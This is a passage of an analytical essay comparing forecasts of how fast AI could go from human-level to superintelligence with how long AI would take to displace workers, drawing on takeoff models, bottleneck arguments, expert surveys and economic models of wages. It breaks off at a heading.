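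In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. It first reaches human level, as defined above, and then superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. In some runs, going from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the intelligence explosion dies down, and AI reaches superintelligence only after more chips become available.

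Research taste matters so much in this model because a company with an automated coder soon runs short of computing power for experiments. Writing code even faster doesn't help much then, but choosing better experiments gets more out of the same chips. If taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling in the median run would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get shorter in 38% of runs, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take about 8 months at the *AI 2027* rate and 22 months at the median rate. Growing supplies of chips and further gains in coding would shorten both times.

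With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, partly because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and manufacture, which he thought could make a real difference over a year or more. He also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments.

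The AI Futures Project's results depend heavily on how quickly AI improves at research taste. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used a median of 3.0 for this rate, while Eli Lifland used 2.1. In a comment on the group's blog, Lifland calculated that using his number instead of Kokotajlo's would increase the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. He based his number partly on how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on various past tasks, though none of those tasks was running an AI company's research.

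The forecasters acknowledge that only some of their numbers rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on how long the takeoff would last than on when it would begin. He expected to learn little about the takeoff's length from new data within the following year, because he thought the main disagreement was about how to model a takeoff in the first place.

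### When does the clock start?

The takeoff interval starts when AI matches top experts at nearly everything, but both models start from less capable AI. Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that can replace average AI researchers and count years of progress after that. Lifland's percentages are measured from the arrival of an automated coder, which still lacks good research judgement and may be useless as a lawyer or doctor.

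Confusing the time from the automated coder to superintelligence with the time from human-level AI to superintelligence can produce large errors. Suppose the automated coder arrives in January 2028, human-level AI in January 2030 and superintelligence in July 2030. Superintelligence then comes two and a half years after the automated coder but only six months after human-level AI. Someone who added two and a half years to the date of human-level AI would expect superintelligence in July 2032, two years too late. That mistake could easily make it look as if displacement would finish before superintelligence arrived.

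In the two years between the automated coder and human-level AI, AI could replace most programmers and quickly produce software to automate other office jobs, one after another. Those years therefore count towards displacement's head start, even though they aren't part of the takeoff interval.

The step may also be shorter when human-level AI arrives early. Doublings shortened faster than in *AI 2027* in 17% of all the AI Futures forecasters' runs, but in 35% of the runs in which a slightly stronger version of the automated coder arrived in 2027. This is because AI that is unusually good at speeding up research brings both milestones closer. If that is right, the condition from the previous section, H + T < D + L, is easiest to meet when human-level AI comes early, because H and T are then both small.

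Kokotajlo doubts this because companies will have built up far more computing power if human-level AI takes longer to arrive. The AI might also use its chips inefficiently at first, which would leave plenty of room for rapid improvement. A late start could therefore lead to an extremely short takeoff.

### How have the forecasts changed in 2026?

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since it released the model. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for human-level AI became about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected.

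In August, the AI Futures Project corrected the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can use an improved algorithm. This made very fast takeoffs less likely and the takeoff somewhat slower overall. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining made almost no difference, but they used a simple rule to represent it, whereas the AI Futures Project simulated the leading company's training runs. It also clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

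The forecasters still adjusted their August forecasts a good deal by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder arriving by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that going from an automated coder to human-level AI would take at least six months, whatever the model predicted, because real research may have slow steps that the model leaves out. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he capped takeoffs in most runs at two, five or ten years. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

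That forecast lasted less than three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of human-level AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

| Milestone | Forecast as of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
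| Human-level AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues used it to estimate that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic, a leading AI company, to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

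If the superhuman AI researcher and human-level AI both arrive in 2027, the second and third stages will have passed very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar view without using the AI Futures Model. She writes that if the acceleration builds on itself, extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027 and superintelligence a year later, displacement would come first only if it reached its point of no return before the end of 2028.

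These dates may be unreliable. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly, and METR was very unsure how to interpret much of what it saw. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned that their modelling might contain errors, and were still trying to work out why their earlier model had been so far off. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

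*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a more basic objection. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, and its results are weak evidence of how quickly an AI that excels at that research would come to excel at law, management or medicine. The AI Futures Model treats that as one more step in AI research, and its forecasters acknowledge that their conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. METR's findings at Anthropic need not change the minds of people who expect superintelligence to take a long time, since they usually think this step is the difficult one, for instance because AI would need data from fields outside AI research.

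Even within AI research, some kinds of judgement may improve more slowly than others. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, adapts the AI Futures Model to separate two of them. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which a company can check and train AI to do better. The other is judging whether a good test score reflects anything useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, human-level AI arrives in June 2027 in the model. If the second kind improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives in February 2029.

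## Could bottlenecks stretch that step into years or decades?

AI that could do all of an AI researcher's work would still need chips for its experiments, training data and new ideas. If any of these ran short, the takeoff interval could be much longer than in the fastest forecasts.

How much longer the step would take depends on whether the shortage only stops AI progress from speeding up or slows it below its present pace. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in AI hardware grows 2.5-fold and software becomes about 3 times as efficient. Together, these give AI companies the equivalent of roughly ten times as much computing power every year.

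Greenblatt's rough estimate in the previous section implies that six years of progress at the recent pace might take AI from the level of top experts to superintelligence, at least in research. So if bottlenecks cancelled out all the extra help from AIs doing research but left the recent pace unchanged, the step would take about six years. It would take decades only if progress became much slower than it is now. Genewein and colleagues think growth usually flattens out at some point, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

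### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

Researchers test most ideas by training a model and checking whether it has improved, which ties up chips. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of the researchers would be waiting to use them.

An AI workforce equivalent to millions of researchers is realistic. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large a workforce today's chips could support. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an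 uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

How much those researchers would achieve depends on how well their labour can substitute for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives labour (L) and computing power (C) equal weight, research output is

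(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Both inputs start at 1. The table shows how many times faster research becomes if labour grows and computing power stays the same. For σ = 1, where the formula is undefined, output is the square root of L × C.

| Research labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,000 times as much | 4.5 | 32 | 166 |
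| Unlimited | 5.0 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers makes research only five times as fast. The 0.7 figure comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that with an elasticity this low, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. But they acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research.

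The best reason to think σ is higher in AI research than in manufacturing is that researchers who are short of chips have other options, while factory workers can do very little without machines. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, or run smaller ones and extrapolate. Some improvements, such as removing wasted steps from a program, hardly need experiments at all.

Better software also lets each experiment use less computing power, but that may not help. Suppose an experiment is only informative if it uses at least 1% of the computing power that goes into the company's largest model. With a fixed number of chips, the company can then run the same number of useful experiments however efficient its software becomes. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with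 the largest models. They consider it unclear whether experiments have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest ones.

Many AI researchers take this bottleneck seriously. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

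### Would AI run out of data?

An AI could become brilliant at AI research and still have learned very little about running a hospital ward. Today's models learn from about 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, and most jobs don't produce written records on that scale.

The most thorough reply is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the software model in the previous section, works there. The essay examines four ways data could hold AI back.

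The most obvious bottleneck is that AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought expects AI researchers to solve this by inventing a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Human brains show that this is possible. The new method would probably also work outside the data centre, because learning methods carry over between subjects much better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though a program trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI using an efficient method would have some 300 years of experience to learn from.

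A second worry is that AI, which has improved by training on ever more text, could run short of it. According to Chan and colleagues, people will probably not add text to the internet fast enough to sustain even today's pace of AI progress beyond 2028. Forethought doesn't think a software-driven explosion would need much more data, because better software can reach the same ability with less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

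Data quality is harder to dismiss as a bottleneck. Companies now pay experts, such as former investment bankers, to demonstrate difficult tasks for AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better demonstrations itself, for example by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and learning from its best answers.

AI would also face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand current AI techniques partly because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them again on its own inventions, until it had written enough practice material or learned to manage with less.

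Forethought accepts that the last two problems would slow AI progress, but argues that progress would still accelerate, because the problems slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second six weeks, so the second is still much shorter. The essay concludes that it would be surprising if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

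The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the handicap stays the same. An AI that writes its own training material needs a way to check which of its answers are good. That is easy in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy works. If answers become harder to check as AI moves further beyond human experts, each step is harder than the last and progress may not speed up at all. This matters less for AI research than for most other work, because an AI can test a change to its own training and measure the result.

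A shortage of data could also slow progress before AI reaches human level. Forethought thinks it might significantly delay the point at which AI can automate AI research, since there are few good records of how researchers choose what to work on. Human-level AI also has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so a lack of data on law or management would delay it as well as superintelligence. Such delays would give displacement more time to progress before superintelligence arrives, even if the takeoff interval stays short. Companies may also have to collect the missing data by putting AI to work in ordinary offices, which would begin to displace the people there.

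### How much would chip factories and laboratories slow it down?

A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but more chips usually require new factories and data centres, which take years to build. If the step to superintelligence needs far more computing power than companies have when they reach human-level AI, that step will probably take years too.

But data centres that companies began building two years before AI reached human level would keep opening during the takeoff, and AI could help design better chips for existing factories. Long construction times therefore limit how quickly companies can respond to a breakthrough more than they limit the growth already planned.

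Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear by how much.

Waiting for experiments would slow down medicine and materials science even if superintelligent AI did all the thinking, because cells would grow no faster and clinical trials would still have to wait to see whether patients recover. These delays are a weaker reason to expect superintelligence itself to come late, because the best human biologists face them too. An AI could surpass those biologists by designing better experiments and drawing better conclusions from the results.

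### Will good ideas become too hard to find?

In many fields, from computer chips to farming, it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI research could become much harder in the same way. Whether more AI labour would make up for this depends on the returns to research, r, which must be above 1 for progress to speed up.

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. In a simple model based on the averages of these estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

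This is far more acceleration than in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where each doubling was only about 3% shorter than the last. The main reason is that the simple model leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The model also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if they share the same computers. Researchers and chips probably became more plentiful during the same years, and some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers probably came from the chips. Chan and colleagues warn that r may be too high for this reason.

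Some inventions also pay off only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains unless companies train with a lot of computing power. Forethought thinks software might improve only half as fast if companies could no longer train ever larger models. That would halve r, and it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would put all three below 1. Davidson and Houlden had already made a similar reduction, which is partly why their median is only 1.2.

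The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down. But r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and because one brilliant AI researcher may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

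Even with r below 1, the initial speed-up from AI researchers would allow a burst of progress, as the previous section's table showed. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would slow progress mostly later. If the burst ended before AI reached superintelligence, the remaining progress could take years.

### Would the whole economy have to automate first?

Erdil and Barnett think AI will change the world mainly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They expect automated research to play a much smaller part than most people in the AI industry think it will, both before and after AI can do everything a researcher does.

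They estimate that research and development spending accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that wants to earn as much as possible from AI should therefore sell it to do ordinary jobs.

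They also argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that just 6 require only abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks does, and the other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all these tasks could already do many routine jobs.

Finally, they expect AI research to run short of computing power, for the reason shown in the σ = 0.7 column above. Companies would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if firms throughout the chip industry, and probably their suppliers, used it. Erdil and Barnett therefore predict several waves of automation that disrupt labour markets around the world before AI brings explosive economic or technological progress. They recommend planning for AI to take over jobs across several years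 or even decades.

If they are right, the timing argument is much weaker. Superintelligence would depend on an economy that AI had already largely automated, so most of the displacement would happen before superintelligence arrived.

Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030, software then stops improving, and superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much computing power. At Genewein and colleagues' rates of hardware progress and investment growth, companies would reach that amount in a little over five years, but they would have to spend about 120 times as much on chips as in 2030. If the economy couldn't support that, spending might grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grew 20% a year, superintelligence would arrive around 2042. By then the economy would be more than eight times as large, and AI would presumably be doing most of the work. If displacement began in 2026 and took 15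 years, people would have reached the point of no return in 2041.

The three parts of Erdil and Barnett's case are not equally strong. One relies on the value of research to the whole economy, which matters little to a company deciding how to use its own AI. A former researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A better model also attracts customers from rivals, so a company may have good reason to automate its own research first, even if ordinary work is the larger market.

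The medical scientist example also applies poorly to AI research, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and don't have to prepare tissue samples. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may automate AI research before most other work, partly because the companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

The argument about computing power is much stronger. Erdil and Barnett support it by noting that years of better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated research. That evidence is now out of date, but later developments partly fit their view. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Yet Lifland and colleagues put progress there at only 1.7 times its historical rate in autumn 2026. Evidently, other things, such as experiments and judgement, still held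 research back after most of the coding was automated. It is not yet clear how much AI can ease those constraints too.

### What do surveyed experts expect?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date was 2060.

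Some participants also estimated how soon after that point AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. Their median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years, which leaves a 40% chance of a takeoff interval longer than 30 years. These answers had barely changed since 2016. The starting point for these estimates is more demanding than human-level AI as defined here, since it includes physical tasks and requires AI to be cheaper than people.

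The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The panel considered AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050.

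| Who answered | What AI has to be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same as for the expert panel | 2047, if before 2100 |

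The gap between 2047 and 2116 is strange, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ by almost 70 years. People asked about occupations had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. They may also have pictured employers replacing everyone, although the question asked only what would be feasible.

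Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on the form of the answer. Those who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a combined answer of 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for particular years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. Extending that progress at the same rate put human-level performance a median of 19 years away.

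The panel's date of 2050 also depends on how the question was worded. It assumes that the standard is met before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date for an even chance would be later, probably in the second half of the 2050s. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercially available system had met the standard. An AI company might use such a system in its own research well before selling it, and the experts might then take time to agree.

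In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasting experts estimated how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at only 18%, even in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of a similar speed-up, but they assumed that AI had taken over all of the research.

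Most of the AI company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought the route to automated AI research was fairly clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they may also have joined because they already believed in rapid progress, and their employers need to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, so the difference may not hold for the whole field.

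Expert forecasts have recently tended to underestimate what AI can do. In 2023, surveyed researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results that AI produced in 2026, including a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts predicted the best score on a difficult programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on a recent set of problems soon after the survey closed.

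These are good reasons to expect human-level AI earlier, though not necessarily 20 years earlier. Computers can check proofs and programs automatically, which makes both unusually easy for AI to practise, but most professional work can't be checked this way. People who predict test scores well also don't seem to share any particular view of the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups were about equally accurate about 2025.

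## How long would AI take to displace workers across the economy?

A five-year takeoff would be short compared with a displacement of workers that took thirty years, but long compared with one that took three. How long displacement takes depends partly on when AI becomes able to replace workers and partly on how quickly employers then replace them.

### Why has automation not caused lasting unemployment?

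When machines took over most farm work, people found other jobs. According to *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, this happened because there is nearly always something useful for an idle person to do. Professional families used to have cooks and maids, and many would hire them again if they could afford to. Servants became rare because other employers offered them better jobs.

Whether people can stay in the same trade depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. People can only eat so much, so farms that grew more food per worker ended up with fewer workers. Software employment has grown instead. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) that the amount of software has grown about a millionfold, and that the United States went from almost no programmers around 1950 to millions today.

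Machines have rarely taken over a whole occupation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. Many others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology ended demand for the service.

In all these cases, people could still do many things that machines couldn't, but advanced AI might take that advantage away. In a comment on *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, a reader objects that new technology creates skills nobody had imagined. For example, nobody could read 10,000 years ago or write a program 500 years ago. But new kinds of work would keep people employed only if people did the work better or more cheaply than AI, and an AI that learns as well as a person could learn it too.

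### Hanson's model of wages

*Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) sets out the standard model of how automation could first help workers and then hurt them. In this model, every job makes the other jobs more valuable, just as faster packing in a warehouse lets its drivers deliver more parcels. When a computer takes over one job, workers in the remaining jobs therefore become more productive. Employers first automate the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage over computers, then move on to harder ones as computers get cheaper.

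The wage in this model is proportional to

(1 − b) × Y/H

where b is the share of job types that computers do, Y is total output and H is the number of human workers. While computers do only a few jobs, b hardly matters and wages rise with output per person. Later, the shrinking share of jobs left to people matters more. If computers go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75%, the human share falls from 75% to 25%, and output per person has to triple just to keep wages where they were.

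Hanson calculates that this change could take only four years. He assumes that the price of computers halves every two years, that output per person grows by 22% a year, and that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones. In four years, output per person grows about 2.2-fold, less than the threefold growth needed to keep wages from falling, so wages fall by about a quarter. If people's advantage were thirty times as large in the harder jobs, the same change would take about eight years at those rates.

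In the model, once computers do nearly all jobs, wages fall almost as fast as computer prices, unless customers especially value being served by a person. The economy also grows much faster. In a simpler version of the model, it goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, mainly because firms can add machine workers as fast as they need them. If some jobs are still done only by people, the economy might double every 27 months, and wages could keep rising with it.

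Hanson's four-year figure is based only on prices. He assumes that firms can produce new machines instantly and put them straight to work, which ignores most of the reasons real companies are slow to change. He also keeps the pace of technological progress fixed in most of his calculations. If AI sped up progress, computer prices might fall faster than he assumes.

### Why the last task matters so much

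The same pattern can occur within a single job. Suppose an insurance assessor works ten hours a day and has to do ten one-hour tasks to settle a claim. Suppose also that AI does the tasks it takes over almost instantly and at almost no cost.

| Tasks AI can do | Hours of human work per claim | Claims settled per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | No assessor needed |

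With nine tasks automated, the assessor settles ten times as many claims as before and may earn much more. If there are no extra claims, the insurer needs only one assessor in ten, and the other nine have to look for work elsewhere. They can probably find it as long as other jobs still include tasks that AI can't do.

Now suppose AI can also do the tenth task, for $2 per claim. The insurer has no reason to pay a person more than that, so an assessor who settles ten claims a day can earn at most $20 a day. AI had made the assessor's work more valuable for years, but that work now suddenly loses nearly all its value.

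Software development seems to be at a much earlier stage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more releases. We would expect roughly this if writing code took up a quarter of developers' working time, since cutting that time to almost nothing would raise output by about a third. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding.

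### What would people earn if AI could do everything?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, is supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work because the computing power needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere.

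Workers in this economy earn no more than it would cost to replace them with AI. If an AI could do a nurse's job with $50,000 worth of computing power a year, no hospital would pay a nurse more than that. Wages therefore level off while output keeps growing along with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. He reasons that people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy can't leave workers worse off as a group. He acknowledges that this argument fails if land or another resource is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

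In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would benefit. They note that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They also worry that the owners of AI companies could become powerful enough to stop paying workers the full value of what they produce.

Recent research on less complete automation also finds that wages can rise while the labour share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in US real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI lowers the labour share whenever its elasticity of substitution with labour is above 1, but lowers wages only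 if the elasticity is much higher.

It is hard to say when displacement begins, because the labour share can fall even while every worker gets a pay rise. Gradual disempowerment is about influence, and firms depend less on workers as a group when the labour share falls. Workers whose wages are rising also have less reason to resist. An economist watching only wages and unemployment might therefore date the start of displacement years too late.

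### Would there be enough computing power?

Restrepo describes two extreme paths an economy could take to full automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when they can afford to, and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful and the only limit is what AI can do, firms automate each task as soon as AI masters it. Wages can then jump up or down, and they always drop when AI masters the last task in an occupation, as they did for the insurance assessor.

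Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain can perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that comparison, those computers could replace at most 100,000 people, and replacing billions would take an enormous amount of construction.

But a comparison based on the computing power AI models actually use gives a very different answer. As discussed in the previous section, Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If that capacity grew tenfold a year, in line with recent growth in computing power and software efficiency, it would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in a little over two years. Across their range of estimates, it would take between one and just over three years.

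This is probably the better guide for office work, because it starts from how much text a model must produce to do a day's work. It could still be too optimistic, since AI good enough to replace experts might need more computing power than today's models. But a chip shortage seems more likely to delay the displacement of office workers by a few years than by decades.

Cost could delay automation for longer in other kinds of work. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting goods by camera. It found that employing people for those tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

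AI has been getting cheaper faster than that. If hardware prices and software keep improving at the rates in the previous section, the cost of the same computing work will fall by a factor of 4.5 each year. A drop that would take twenty years if costs halved annually would then take about nine. These rates apply only to computing, though, so installing cameras in a bakery and connecting them to its other equipment won't get cheaper that quickly.

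### What slows adoption down?

Even after AI can do a job well and cheaply, employers may take years to replace the people who do it. Some delays come from the law. If a country requires a licensed pharmacist to approve each prescription, a pharmacy can't replace its last pharmacist, however good its AI is. Liability has a similar effect. An engineering firm that uses AI to design a bridge still needs someone to take responsibility if the bridge fails, and its insurer may insist that a human engineer check the calculations.

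Firms also have to reorganise before they get much benefit from a new technology. O'Reilly notes that early attempts to electrify factories brought little advantage. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. American power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors didn't provide half the mechanical power in the country's factories until about 1920.

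An office could have the same problem. An AI that writes a report in a minute saves little time if five managers still take a week each to approve it. To save more, the company has to decide which approvals it can drop, and those managers may be the ones deciding.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not trust the AI enough to use it while it still makes mistakes. If AI learns to manage with much less data, as Forethought expects (see the previous section), this delay would be shorter but would not disappear.

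Even a company that trusts its AI may lay off few people. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI tends to reduce employment through slower hiring, because layoffs are expensive and the firm loses the knowledge of the people who leave. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it still has about half its staff after six and a half years. Young people looking for a first job would be affected long before most existing workers.

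Automating physical work would take longer because robots have to be built. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires, and Hanson assumes that firms can produce machines instantly, so neither accounts for this delay. If factories made a million capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would take ten years to make a billion. As explained earlier, this would delay mass unemployment more than disempowerment.

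### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Simple measures of adoption suggest that generative AI is spreading faster than personal computers did. In the United States, 40% of adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% had adopted personal computers within three years. In a passage quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this shows faster adoption. A personal computer was expensive, while anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot. The comparison also ignores how many hours people spent using each technology.

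The figures also count users rather than displaced workers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, even though no cook loses a job. Electrification is a better comparison because firms had to reorganize their work around it, though AI could spread faster because most offices already have the computers and networks it needs. Adoption could therefore take far longer than two years but much less than forty.

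### Narayanan's case against a sudden shock

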